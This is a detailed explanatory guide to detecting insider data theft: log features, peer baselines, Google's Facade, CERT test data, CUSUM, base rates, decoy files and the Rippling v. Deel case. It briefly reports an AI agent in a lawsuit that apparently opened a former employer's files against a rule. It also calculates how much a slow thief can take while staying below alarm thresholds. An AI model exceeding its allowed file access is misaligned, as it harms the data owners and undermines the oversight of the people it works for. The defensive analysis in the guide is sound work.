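Privacy is a better reason than storage to keep fewer access records, because the log shows who read the parental leave policy or the page on filing a complaint. The company can delete records about such pages early and limit who may search the rest. Storage is rarely a good reason, since 800,000 lines a day at 200 bytes each take up 160 MB, or 40 GB in a year of 250 working days. An ordinary laptop could hold ten years of that.

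### From records to scores

Software can't compare raw log lines very usefully, so it first turns them into features, which are numbers that describe behaviour. Examples are the number of documents a person opened in a week, the share that came from their own projects and the share they opened at night. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) uses 17 such features, including unusual email attachments, use of USB drives and actions that don't fit the person's job.

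Good features seem to matter more than clever statistics. Jurišić and Tomičić (2026) concluded this in *The Cert Dataset Decade* from 131 studies of insider detection. They also report that combining features for single sessions, days and weeks detects slow theft better.

The software can then compare each person with their own past and with a peer group. An engineer who suddenly starts working at night stands out against their own record, even if half the team does the same. A salesperson who has always worked at night stands out only when compared with colleagues.

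Job titles make poor peer groups, since "software engineer" may cover people who work on chips and people who work on billing. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes a better method, which ranks each person's 20 closest peers by the security groups and mailing lists they share. It uses a formula from text search that gives common items less weight, so sharing a list with 12 people should count for more than sharing the all-staff list.

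### When the bytes look normal and the subjects don't

In the earlier invented example, an engineer who prepares training data opened 12 chip design documents from Singapore. Suppose the trip and the new laptop were genuine, but the engineer keeps reading about chips after returning to San Francisco. The security team compares one week of the engineer's activity with that of their 20 closest peers.

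| Measure for one week | Engineer | Peer mean | Peer standard deviation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data downloaded | 410 MB | 400 MB | 80 MB | 0.1 |
| Documents opened | 1,030 | 990 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Documents from other teams' projects | 24 | 6 | 4 | 4.5 |

The standard deviation measures how far the peers typically are from their mean. The score is the engineer's figure minus the peer mean, divided by the standard deviation, so the last row gives (24 − 6) / 4 = 4.5. Opening 40 more documents than the average peer is unremarkable, but opening 18 more from other teams' projects is very unusual. An alarm based on bytes or on the total number of documents would miss the unusual access to other teams' projects.

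A score of 4.5 doesn't translate directly into a probability. If reading habits followed a bell curve, a score that high would occur by chance about once in 300,000 cases, but such scores are much more common because a few honest people read very widely. The team should leave the engineer out of the peer group, because an extreme value raises the group's mean and standard deviation. If the calculation included the engineer as a 21st member, the score could never exceed 4.5, however many documents the engineer opened.

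The last row also depends on project labels, which are often missing or out of date. A relevance score based on links between people can largely replace them. Suppose the engineer shares small meetings, code reviews or a manager with 80 colleagues, who make up 2% of the company. For each document, the software calculates what share of earlier openings came from those 80 people, then divides it by 2%, the share expected by chance.

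A typical document about training data might have a share of 60%, which gives it a relevance of 30. Everyone reads the holiday policy, so its share is about 2% and its relevance is 1. Of the 24 documents from other projects, 18 have a share of only 0.1% and a relevance of 0.05. The other six have a share of 10% and a relevance of 5, because some of the engineer's colleagues read them to find out how quickly the chips need data.

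The engineer probably has the same reason for reading those six. The other 18 are worth asking the manager about, but they don't justify an accusation, because the engineer may be hoping to join the chip team.

### Google's relevance score

Google has used a more elaborate relevance score since 2018. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which covers documents, database tables and internal websites. The system represents each person by job type, length of employment and colleagues, with more weight on those they work with most. It represents each document by its previous readers and ignores the contents. A neural network compares the two and gives a high score to a poor match.

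Google had too few known thieves to train the network on, so the researchers invented mismatches. They took a document that one employee had opened and paired it with a different employee chosen at random. The network learned to tell these pairs from real ones. In theory, this makes it rank each event by how much more often that kind of person and that kind of document occur together than they would by chance:

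P(person and document) / (P(person) × P(document))

A low ratio produces a high suspicion score. A document isn't suspicious just because few people read it, and neither is an employee just because their job is unusual.

To score a person, Facade takes seven days of activity, groups similar events and adds up the highest score from each group. Fifty pages from one unfamiliar project therefore count about as much as one page, while visits to five unrelated projects are counted five times. Facade also discards an unusual event if several people with similar colleagues did similar things at about the same time, because they have probably all started a new task. This rule assumes that thieves seldom work together, so it could help a thief who recruits colleagues, whom CERT calls an "ambitious leader".

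Google tested Facade on 15 employees who volunteered to act as malicious insiders for two weeks. Each looked for sensitive information outside their normal work, on one of four subjects that included unpublished AI research and model weights. The volunteers chose their own methods, and their activity was mixed with that of more than 100,000 other employees. Analysts who investigated the ten people Facade ranked as most suspicious each day would have found three or four of the 15.

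That is impressive for ten investigations a day, but Facade missed at least 11 of the volunteers. The calculation also assumes that an analyst always recognises a thief, which seems optimistic. And Google asked the volunteers to read outside their own area, which is exactly what Facade looks for.

Kantchelian and colleagues say Facade can't detect an employee who steals files directly relevant to their own work. Google was already using Facade when Ding began copying in 2022. His job gave him a plausible reason to read at least some of the files he took, which may be part of why nobody recognised the theft.

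Google excludes private meetings, personal accounts and general web browsing from the data Facade uses. It also checks whether Facade flags certain categories of employees too often. Other companies should copy this check, because a system based on who works with whom could easily single out people with few colleagues near them.

### Tests on imaginary companies

Few researchers can test a detector inside a real company, because companies don't publish logs of what their staff do. Most use the CERT data instead, a set of simulated logs that Carnegie Mellon University and the firm ExactData made for a US defence research programme. Glasser and Lindauer, who describe the work in *Bridging the Gap*, simulated 500 days of logins, emails, web visits and file use at an imaginary organisation, then added a few insiders who followed scripts. In one script, an employee grows angry after colleagues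 lose their jobs, becomes less punctual and uploads documents to Dropbox.

Researchers have used several versions of the CERT insider threat dataset. In version 4.2, 70 of the 1,000 employees are insiders, and in version 6.2, five of the 4,000 are. Jurišić and Tomičić found that nearly half of the studies they reviewed used version 4.2, while fewer than a quarter used the more realistic version 6.2. Detection is much easier when one employee in 14 is an insider. But version 6.2 has so few insiders that catching one more raises the detection rate by 20 percentage points, so results on it depend heavily on luck.

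The insiders in version 4.2 also leave a lot of evidence. *Insight-LLM* (2025) counts 7,316 planted events among 32.8 million, or about 105 for each insider. Alghamdi and colleagues chose their features to cover every kind of behaviour in the documented scenarios, which a company can't do because it doesn't know a thief's plan in advance.

Glasser and Lindauer, who designed the data, acknowledge these limits. They had no comparable real data, so they chose most of the settings by judgement, and the logs came out cleaner than real ones. They wrote each theft by hand, and only a few really differed from one another. They point out that researchers can use the data to test whether software finds the heaviest users of USB drives, but not whether those people are more likely to be thieves.

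Newer simulations suggest that high scores on the CERT data don't carry over to more realistic data. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) had AI agents play the staff of 20-person technology, finance and medical organisations for a month. Five security experts rated the resulting logs 4.20 out of 5 for realism, compared with 1.78 for the CERT data. The researchers tested four detectors using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are correct. The detectors scored 0.91 to 0.96 on the CERT data but 0.69 to 0.82 on the new data.

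Detectors trained on the CERT data did far worse when tested on the new organisations, typically flagging all the innocent activity. Even the new data makes detection easier than it would be in practice, because attacks make up about a fifth of its log entries.

### Language models as detectors

Some recent studies use a language model to read the logs and judge them. The best system that Alghamdi and colleagues tested on the CERT data caught 94% of the malicious groups of events, and 49% of its alarms were correct. Flagging every group would have been correct 46% of the time, because 46% of the groups in the test set were malicious. Their figures imply that the system flagged about 86% of the harmless groups, so it would be useless as an alarm in a real company.

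*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models on 51 days of records from another imaginary company. Every model identified both deliberate insiders in the main test. On records from before the thefts began, most models flagged only one of 48 innocent employees, but one flagged 39. That model had the same final accuracy score as seven others, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy could easily choose it.

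Eight of the ten models also incorrectly identified an employee as the culprit when somebody else had taken over his account, even though his normal work continued on his usual devices at the same time. Flynt's logs were easier than real ones in one respect, because when a thief moved an archive of copied files, the record included the day the copying started.

*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) found that a detector can react to who people are instead of what they do. A language model read a record of each employee's day in the CERT data and gave high scores to days it predicted badly. When the score covered both the employee's actions and a description of the employee, including a simulated personality, a day with theft outscored an honest day by the same insider 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scoring only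 the actions raised this to 85%. A company should therefore test whether its software can distinguish the days when a thief steals from the same person's honest days, as well as whether it can identify thieves.

Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 both to generate the logs and to detect the thefts in them. It did better than GPT-4o, but it may have had an advantage because it had generated the logs.

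A more convincing method is to plant invented thefts in real records, as Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues did in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*. This tests whether the detector can distinguish the thefts from real honest behaviour. Google's exercise is better still, because real employees decided what to open. A company considering a detector should ask the seller to run a similar exercise on the company's own logs, with volunteers whose plans the seller doesn't know.

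### How a baseline goes wrong

New employees have no access history, so the company can compare them only with their peers. Facade partly avoids this problem because it uses a person's colleagues instead of their name, but someone in their first week hasn't worked with many people. New staff also read widely to learn the job, and software that is set to allow this will also allow a planted employee to do it. Opening sensitive compartments to new staff gradually is safer than relying on detection in their first months.

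Changing jobs within the company can suddenly make an honest person look suspicious. Google reduces this problem by updating the colleagues in each person's profile daily. Other companies can at least send job changes from the personnel system to the monitoring software, and compare the person with both the old and new teams for a month or so. If the person is still reading the old team's documents after that, somebody probably forgot to remove their access.

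If a thief was already stealing when the baseline began, the theft looks like part of their normal work. An engineer who has opened 24 documents from other projects every week for years would score about zero against their own past, but would still score 4.5 against their peers. Microsoft's monitoring tool uses baselines of seven to 180 days, so a theft as long as Ding's could fill an entire baseline.

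Gradual change causes a similar problem. Suppose an engineer normally opens five documents a week from other projects, with a standard deviation of four, and the number rises steadily to 18 over a year. A baseline covering the previous 26 weeks also rises, reaching 14.6 by the end of the year. The engineer's score is then only about 0.8, even though the extra documents total about 340. Against a fixed baseline from the start of the year, the score is more than 3. The company should keep an old baseline alongside the current one. Adding up small deviations over time would also help.

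Google's experiments support keeping old models. At its strictest alarm settings, Facade did almost as well when its training data ended a year before the exercise as when the data was recent. The researchers also added copies of the volunteers' activity to the training data as if it were normal. Facade could still find some of that activity with up to four copies added, but did worse than chance with 256. If an old model flags somebody and the current one doesn't, the person's job may have changed, or the current model may have learned to treat theft as normal.

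### AI agents under an employee's login

Many employees now give part of their work to AI agents, which can read thousands of files in a few minutes. If an agent uses the employee's login, nobody can tell its actions from the employee's in any later log, as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out. Mixing the two can ruin the employee's baseline. Suppose an engineer opens about 200 documents a day, with a standard deviation of 40, and starts using an agent that reads 3,000 files every other day. The standard deviation of the daily total rises to about 1,500. Copying 600 extra documents in one day would once have raised that day's total by 15 standard deviations, but now it raises it by only 0.4.

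The remedy is to give each agent its own identity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a short-lived permission that names the employee, the task, the tools the agent may use and where it may send data. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that login tokens can already name both the employee and the agent, so each log entry can record who authorised an action and which agent carried it out.

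Agents that the company hasn't approved are harder to distinguish from the employees using them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes employees who install agents on work laptops to get more done, often without knowing that a policy exists. Some write their own, which have no product name or installer for security software to recognise. Speed can be a clue, since a person can't open 50 documents in a second. As with chatbots, offering staff a good approved alternative probably helps more than trying to detect unapproved ones.

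Once the company has separate logs, it needs a different baseline for agents. Facade doesn't cover them because it relies on meetings, code reviews and managers. An agent's task is a better guide to what it should read. If an employee tells an agent to fix a billing error, the agent may need 3,000 files of billing code, but it has no obvious reason to open a training recipe.

An employee can also tell an agent to collect documents for them. Even if the company logs agents separately, investigators should be able to see an employee's activity together with that of every agent working for them. The company should keep the instructions that employees give their agents.

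## Adding up weak signals and setting the alarm level

A slow theft may become visible only when the company adds up activity over many days. But these totals can reveal only a limited amount, and any alarm based on them will also go off for honest people. Both limits are fairly easy to calculate.

### How much a patient thief can take

Suppose an account normally sends about 1,000 MB a day out of the company's network, with a standard deviation (σ) of 200 MB. A thief using the account adds δ megabytes a day for n days, or nδ in total. The ordinary variation builds up more slowly, because busy days and quiet days partly cancel out. If the days are independent, the standard deviation of the n-day total is only σ√n. The theft therefore stands out by this many standard deviations:

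nδ / (σ√n) = δ√n / σ

If the alarm goes off when the total is z standard deviations above normal, the thief has to keep this number below z. The total taken, nδ, must then stay below

zσ√n

With σ = 200 MB, z = 3 and a working year of 250 days, the limit is 3 × 200 × 15.8, or about 9.5 GB a year, which is 38 MB a day. A thief who takes exactly this much has a 50% chance of setting off the alarm, since ordinary variation is as likely to push the total above the limit as below it.

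Spreading a bulk theft over many days therefore helps the thief little. The same rule allows 600 MB in a single day but only about 16 times as much over 250 days, because doubling the total takes four times as long. Stealing the 2 TB of model weights in the earlier example would take about 11 million working days, or 44,000 years.

But volume alone will never reveal the theft of a 2 MB customer list, which is a hundredth of the standard deviation in daily volume. It probably wouldn't have revealed Linwei Ding's theft either. The 14,000 pages he took, roughly 1.4 GB, would have raised this account's yearly total by less than half a standard deviation.

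The company can detect much smaller thefts by counting something that varies less. In an earlier example, an engineer opened 200 documents a day with a standard deviation of 40. By the formula, a thief could hide about 1,300 extra documents in that count over 120 working days. If the company counts only documents from other teams' projects, and these have a standard deviation of four a week, the limit over the same 24 weeks is 59.

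*A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (Caulfield, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which a thief chooses a route and a speed while a defender chooses alarm thresholds. The best defence put the tightest thresholds on the connections whose normal traffic varied least. The model's alarms check one period at a time and keep no running total. When there was more data to steal, the thief's best plan was to steal at about the same rate for longer, up to 350 periods instead of 40 or 50.

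### When the limit is too optimistic

The formula assumes the days are independent and the company knows the account's true average. In practice, busy days tend to cluster, for example before a product launch. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5 and fades steadily after that, the standard deviation of a long total is about 1.7 times as large, and the thief's limit rises from 9.5 GB to about 16 GB.

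An error in the average is worse because it repeats every day instead of cancelling out. If the company estimates the average from only 60 days, the limit over 250 days rises to about 22 GB. Over longer periods, the limit grows almost in proportion to time rather than to its square root. It is therefore worth collecting a longer baseline before relying on the total, as long as the person's job hasn't changed during that time.

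Researchers found the same square-root pattern in steganography, which means hiding a message inside an ordinary file such as a photograph. Ker and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tested three ways of hiding data in images against four detection methods. The amount of data they could hide at a given risk of detection grew roughly with the square root of the image's size, so an image four times as large could hide only about twice as much.

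*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proved a similar law for radio. A sender hiding a signal in background noise can reliably send only about √n bits in n uses of the channel. If the sender tries to send more, either an eavesdropper will almost certainly detect the signal in the long run, or the intended receiver will make errors.

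Both laws hold because the evidence in each observation is proportional to the square of the change. If a thief halves the daily amount, each day provides a quarter as much evidence, so the company needs four times as many days to be equally sure, and the thief takes twice as much in total over that time.

*Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels* (2016) studies the case closest to slow exfiltration, in which a sender hides extra packets (the small units in which networks carry data) in someone else's traffic. If about a million packets normally pass and they arrive at random, the sender can hide only on the order of a thousand more.

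In *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009) proved the law for data in which each element depends on the one before, so it doesn't require fully independent observations. But they also note that the law doesn't cover someone who could imitate the original data perfectly, and who could therefore hide an amount proportional to its size. Some models allow the same faster growth, according to *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013). An insider who photographs only documents their job requires them to open is in a similar position, because the theft adds nothing to any count and no running total can reveal it.

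### CUSUM, a running total with an alarm

A company doesn't know when a theft will start, so it can't simply add up a fixed 250 days. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, deals with this by restarting the total whenever there is no sign of an increase. Factories use it to notice when a machine has drifted slightly out of adjustment. For each account, the software updates one number, S, at the end of each day:

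S today = max(0, S yesterday + (x − μ)/σ − k)

Here x is the day's figure, μ is the account's normal average and σ is its standard deviation. The software works out how many standard deviations the day was above or below average, subtracts an allowance, k, so that ordinary variation doesn't build up, and adds the result to yesterday's sum. If the new sum is negative, the software sets it to zero, because a negative sum built up over a quiet month could hide a later theft. The alarm goes off when the sum, S, exceeds a chosen level, h.

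This invented example uses the account above, with an average of 1,000 MB, a standard deviation of 200 MB, an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm level of 5.

| Day | Data sent | Standard deviations from average | CUSUM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 900 MB | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,240 MB | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1,060 MB | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1,300 MB | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1,180 MB | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 1,340 MB | 1.7 | 3.1 |
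| 7 | 1,220 MB | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 1,400 MB | 2.0 | 5.2 (alarm) |

No single day came close to a three-standard-deviation limit of 1,600 MB. The sum was last at zero on day 1, so an analyst would first look at what changed on day 2. The daily average since then is about 1,250 MB, which suggests an increase of 250 MB over the usual level.

According to the university slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), the allowance should be half the increase that the company wants to catch. CUSUM then detects that increase faster on average than any other chart with the same false alarm rate. This is because each day's contribution measures how much more likely the day's figure is if the account's average has risen by δ than if it hasn't changed. If the figures follow a bell curve, the logarithm of this likelihood ratio is δ(y − δ/2), where y is the day's distance from average and both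 y and δ are in standard deviations.

Statisticians have worked out how long CUSUM takes to raise an alarm. The figures below come from *XCHART Statement*, part of a SAS Institute software manual, and the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. The last column is 5,000 employees divided by the average gap between false alarms.

| Alarm | Average days between false alarms for one person | Average days to catch an increase of half a standard deviation | False alarms a day for 5,000 staff |
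| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-day limit of 3σ, rises and falls | 370 | 155 | 14 |
| CUSUM, allowance 0.5, level 5, rises and falls | 465 | 38 | 11 |
| CUSUM, allowance 0.5, level 5, rises only | 931 | 38 | 5 |
| CUSUM, allowance 0.25, level 10, rises only | 2,072 | 37 | 2 |

The usual figure of 465 days includes alarms for unusual decreases. A company looking for theft can normally ignore those, which halves the number of false alarms. An allowance of 0.25 is better still for catching an increase of half a standard deviation, as Bourazas's rule predicts. But it catches large thefts more slowly, taking about six days to detect an increase of two standard deviations, compared with four for an allowance of 0.5.

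The company can also keep a single-day limit to catch sudden thefts. In the example, an increase of half a standard deviation is 100 MB a day, so a thief would take about 3.8 GB in 38 days. CUSUM limits the damage from slow theft of bulky material but doesn't prevent the theft.

The company can also start an employee's sum at half the alarm level instead of zero, which could be useful when the employee has just given notice. According to the textbook chapter, this reduces the average time to catch an increase of one standard deviation from 10.4 days to 6.4, with only slightly more false alarms.

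These figures are for data that follow a bell curve with a known average, so false alarms will probably be more common in real office data. Before using CUSUM, a company should run it on a year or two of old records and count the alarms. It can then adjust the alarm level to fit its own staff.

*Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) scored insider activity in six-day sequences and found that combining only the two most suspicious days worked best, which is some evidence against adding up every day. Six days is too short to test a theft that lasts a year, but the result makes sense for thieves who are active on only a few days, and Ding didn't upload files every day. A company could reasonably run both methods. It shouldn't average the scores, because a few suspicious days would disappear among hundreds of ordinary ones.

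### Why most alarms are false

A new project can set off a CUSUM alarm just as theft can. Even if nobody changed projects, an average of 931 days between false alarms for each person would mean about 1,340 false alarms a year among 5,000 people. If two of those people are thieves and the software catches both, only about 0.15% of the year's alarms identify a thief.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains why this surprises people. We tend to judge an alarm by how accurate the test is and forget that the base rate, in this case how rare thieves are, matters just as much.

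Imagine a much better test that a company runs once on its 5,000 employees. It catches 90% of thieves and has a false positive rate of 1%. If there are two thieves, it will flag 1.8 of them on average. It will also flag 1% of the 4,998 innocent people, or about 50. The share of alarms that are right is

1.8 / (1.8 + 50) = 3.5%

Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are real to only about 4%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would increase it to 26%. Axelsson found the same imbalance in a hypothetical computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks. Even with perfect detection, the false alarm rate had to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real.

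The share of alarms that are right depends on the base rate, which is unknown. With 20 thieves in the same company, 27% of the alarms would be right, and with none, all of them would be wrong. A seller who promises "99% accuracy" without giving a base rate hasn't told the buyer how many alarms will be worth investigating. The buyer should also ask what period the false positive rate covers, since 1% a day produces about 50 false alarms a day and 1% a year produces about one a week.

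Analysts who see mostly false alarms may also get worse at recognising real ones. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier study in which Dutt and colleagues trained two groups to judge simulated security alarms. For one group, 52% of the training alarms were real, and for the other, 12% were. Both groups then judged a new set in which 32% were real. The group trained on more real alarms caught more of the real attacks in this set and raised fewer false alarms. In a company where 3.5% of alarms are real, analysts may therefore need regular practice on planted thefts.

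### Combining signals

If a second test has the same rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, investigating only people whom both tests flag raises the share of correct alarms from 3.5% to 76%. On average, both tests flag 1.62 of the two thieves and 0.5 innocent people.

The calculation is simpler with odds. Before any test, the odds that a particular employee is a thief are 2 to 4,998, or about 1 to 2,500. A thief is 90 times as likely as an innocent person to set off the test (90% divided by 1%), so one alarm multiplies the odds by 90. Two alarms multiply them by 8,100, to about 3.2 to 1, or a probability of 76%.

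However, a company that requires both alarms misses 19% of thieves, compared with 10% using one test. If either alarm is enough, the company catches 99% of thieves, but about 100 innocent people set off at least one test and only 2% of alarms are correct.

*Knowing who to watch* (Chivers, Clark and colleagues, 2013) applies the same idea continuously. The method keeps a long-term estimate for each person and updates it with new evidence, which can come from network traffic, document logs, financial records or reports about behaviour. The company looks more closely at anyone with a high estimate. It can then combine signals that arrive months apart without reanalysing everyone's records each time.

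Real signals are rarely independent. An engineer who joins a new project opens unfamiliar documents, downloads more data and works later hours, so three tests may flag one innocent change. Repeating the tests next month doesn't help much, because the engineer will still be on the new project.

Even moderate dependence between the tests removes most of the benefit of combining them. If 30% of the innocent people who set off the first test also set off the second, about 15 of them set off both instead of 0.5. Only 10% of the double alarms are then correct, compared with 76% if the tests were independent. Software that multiplies the odds by 90 for each alarm would greatly overstate the chance of guilt.

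The company can use its own records to check whether the two tests are independent. Nearly everyone on its staff is honest, so nearly everyone who set off both tests in the past was innocent. If the tests were independent, about one person in 10,000 should have set off both. If the actual rate is one in 300, the company should use that rate for the pair instead of multiplying the separate rates.

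It helps to choose signals that don't share innocent causes. A new project can explain why somebody opens unfamiliar documents and downloads more than usual, but not why they failed to declare an outside job. Decoys are particularly useful as a second signal because they produce few false alarms.

### Setting the alarm level

A company can start with the number of alarms its analysts have time to check. If a first check takes two hours, four analysts who each spend six hours a day on alarms can handle 12 a day. CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a level of 5 produces about five false alarms a day for 5,000 people, which the analysts can manage. But if the company applies it separately to six measures, such as downloads, printing and night-time logins, it gets about 32 a day. Raising the level to 6 reduces that to 12, but the average time to catch an increase of half a standard deviation rises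 from 38 days to 51.

AI agents could check more alarms than people can, but they make mistakes. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a study by employees of a security company, gave agents alerts from 74 kinds of attack hidden in the records of two simulated companies. The agents found 82% to 88% of the addresses and other clues that identified an attack, but only 61% to 72% of the clues they reported were correct. They reached at least 96% of the expected conclusions for attacks lasting hours and 86% to 91% for those lasting several days.

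Every alert in the test came from a real attack, so the results don't show whether agents can recognise that an employee is innocent, which is most of the work in a company where most alarms are false. For now, it seems safer to have an agent gather the records for each alarm and an analyst decide what they mean.

The other consideration is what a missed thief would cost. A check is worthwhile when

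probability of theft × loss that the check would prevent > cost of the check

Suppose a check costs $500 in staff time. At the 0.15% chance from the CUSUM example, a check that could save a $5 million training method is worth $7,500 on average, so the company should make it. If the check could save at most a $100,000 customer list, it is worth only $150, and the company should wait for a second signal. The loss used in this calculation should include only what the thief hasn't yet taken, since the check can't undo earlier theft.

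Caulfield's model includes a similar trade-off. With an inspection cost of 100 and a data loss cost of 100,000, the lowest threshold he tested stopped almost all theft but caused so many inspections that it was a poor choice. The highest threshold led to fewer inspections but more data loss, and a threshold between the two had the lowest overall cost. He assumed that every inspection during a theft stops it. Real analysts sometimes dismiss a true alarm, so a company would lose more than in the model.

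*When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) examines how many times someone should have to touch a decoy before the company treats them as a threat. When theft would do much more harm than a false accusation, acting on the first contact can be best. Otherwise it can be better to wait for a second or third. Requiring more contacts looks fairer if nothing else changes, but the company may then add decoys or watch for longer to catch as many thieves as before, which can cancel the benefit to innocent people.

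Companies should not decide whom to accuse by comparing costs alone. If wrongly suspending an employee costs a company $200,000 and missing a thief costs $5 million, that comparison could justify suspending up to 25 innocent people for each thief. Several alarm levels make more sense. A weak signal might lead an analyst to look at records the company already holds, and a stronger one might lead the analyst to ask the manager what the employee is working on. Anything that could harm the employee should require a high probability of theft, however valuable the secret is.

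The alarm level can also differ between groups, which is another advantage of small compartments. A level of 3 detects an increase of half a standard deviation in about 17 days on average. Among 5,000 people it would produce more than 40 false alarms a day, but in a compartment of 40 it would produce about one every three working days, which a single analyst could check.

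## Decoys and marked documents

Suppose the engineer who keeps reading chip documents has set off two alarms that the manager can't explain. Waiting for more data could take months. The company may get an answer sooner by planting a decoy file that nobody needs, because a new project or a busy week would rarely explain why someone opened it.

In *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (2009), Brian Bowen, Shlomo Hershkop and colleagues listed what makes a good decoy. It has to look real, tempt a thief, be easy to find, alert the company when someone opens it and not interfere with ordinary work. The last aim conflicts with making the decoy easy to find, because honest employees will come across it too.

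### Kinds of decoy

| Decoy | Where the company puts it | What a touch shows | Likely innocent touch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False file | A folder outside the suspect's job, under a title that would interest a rival | Somebody using that account opened it | Search indexing or a curious colleague |
| Unused credential | An old script or chat message | Somebody found it and tried to log in with it | A security scan that tests exposed passwords |
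| Empty channel | The chat system, under a name the company mentions only to the people it is testing | Somebody looked for that name | A colleague browsing the list of channels |
| Invented customer | The customer database, with a phone number the company controls | Somebody used the record to make contact | A colleague's routine mailing |

Trying a credential is stronger evidence than opening a file. People click on files by accident, but using a password means copying it, finding the right system and logging in. The account shouldn't give access to anything, so the company loses nothing if a thief gets in.

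An invented customer on a company's customer list can reveal theft even when the company's logs show no copying. If an employee photographs the list and a rival's sales team phones everyone on it, the call to the invented customer reaches a phone that the company owns. The company can give each salesperson a different invented customer, so that the call points to one person's records.

Such a call proves copying but doesn't settle whether the copying was illegal. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone company found four of its invented listings in another publisher's directory. The US Supreme Court still ruled against the telephone company, because copyright didn't protect the names and numbers.

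False files can also reveal who is behind a thief. In *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988), Clifford Stoll describes planting invented files about missile defence on a Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory computer that an intruder had been using. The files gave a postal address for more information, and a letter later arrived from someone in Pittsburgh who could hardly have known about the project without the intruder's help.

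### Innocent touches

Search tools read every file to build an index, and backup and antivirus programs open files too. They normally use their own accounts, which the company can exclude from the alarm. The company should still leave a new decoy in place for a month before relying on it. If six people open the file in that month, it is useless as a test.

The company should avoid decoy titles about pay, layoffs or a colleague's misconduct, since nearly everyone would want to read those. A dull technical title that would interest only a rival works better. The company can also put a notice in front of the file that limits it to a named project, so that anyone who opens it has ignored a clear instruction. An engineer might still open it for an innocent reason, such as hoping to join the chip team.

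Security staff also cause false alarms when they retrace a suspect's steps and open the same files. Two or three people should therefore keep a list of all decoys and of the staff investigating each case.

AI agents are harder to deal with. *A bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* (2026) describes a lawsuit involving a former Capconvert employee who had started a competing service. The court record includes what appears to be a prompt reminding an AI agent that it had broken a rule against opening Capconvert's files. A second bot allegedly disputed that any access had occurred.

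An AI agent that reads 3,000 files to fix a billing error may open a decoy without anyone intending it. If the agent has its own identity in the log, an investigator can check what the employee told it to do. The employee would need to explain an instruction to collect everything about chip design, but not one to fix the billing error.

### Rippling v. Deel

The best-known corporate decoy of recent years is an empty chat channel that Rippling used against Deel, a rival seller of payroll and personnel software. Deel denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided whether Rippling's allegations are true.

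The suspected informant, Keith O'Brien, joined Rippling's Dublin office in July 2023 and managed payroll compliance, according to The Irish Times' *Global human resources giant claims rival used Dublin office employee* (2025). The Irish Times' *Former Irish Rippling employee says he passed information to rival firm* (2025) describes the sworn statement he later gave Ireland's High Court about his recruitment. He had applied unsuccessfully for a job at Deel in March 2024 and stayed in touch with its chief executive, Alex Bouaziz. That September, O'Brien mentioned that he might leave Rippling. He said Bouaziz suggested that he become a spy instead, for €5,000 a month.

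O'Brien said he received a first payment of $6,000 in November 2024 and later ones in cryptocurrency. In his account, Bouaziz told him which terms to search for, and he sent back screenshots and screen recordings through the messaging app Telegram. Rippling would have had trouble detecting this as a file transfer, but its systems logged the searches.

He searched for "Deel" an average of 23 times a day over four months, according to Rippling's *Lawsuit Alleges $12 Billion "Unicorn" Deel Cultivated Spy, Orchestrated Long-Running Trade-Secret Theft* (2025). The results allegedly gave him details of customers considering a switch from Deel, including the prices Rippling planned to offer them. HR Brew (2025) adds that he could open a list of Rippling customers who might leave.

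His use of Slack, the company's chat system, also changed. The Quota's *Tech HR company Rippling alleges competitor Deel sent mole* reports that, according to the complaint, he began previewing channels in November 2024, the month of the first payment. By March 2, 2025, he had made 4,213 preview requests, mostly on his phone. If nearly all of them came after the start of November, he averaged about 49 per working day.

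Rippling claims that it first suspected a mole because Deel had tried to hire its payroll staff over WhatsApp and a journalist had asked about internal messages on payments into Russia. A security review then found that O'Brien had searched for those messages. A payroll manager who looks up one competitor 23 times a day probably stands out from other payroll managers, so comparing their search terms might have exposed him months earlier.

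The searches made O'Brien a suspect but didn't connect him to Deel. To test for a connection, Rippling wrote a letter that mentioned a Slack channel called "d-defectors" and implied that Deel would be interested in its contents. The channel existed, but nobody had ever used it. Rippling sent the letter to three people: Deel's chairman and finance chief, Philippe Bouaziz, who is Alex's father; its head of US legal affairs, Spiros Komis; and an outside lawyer for the company.

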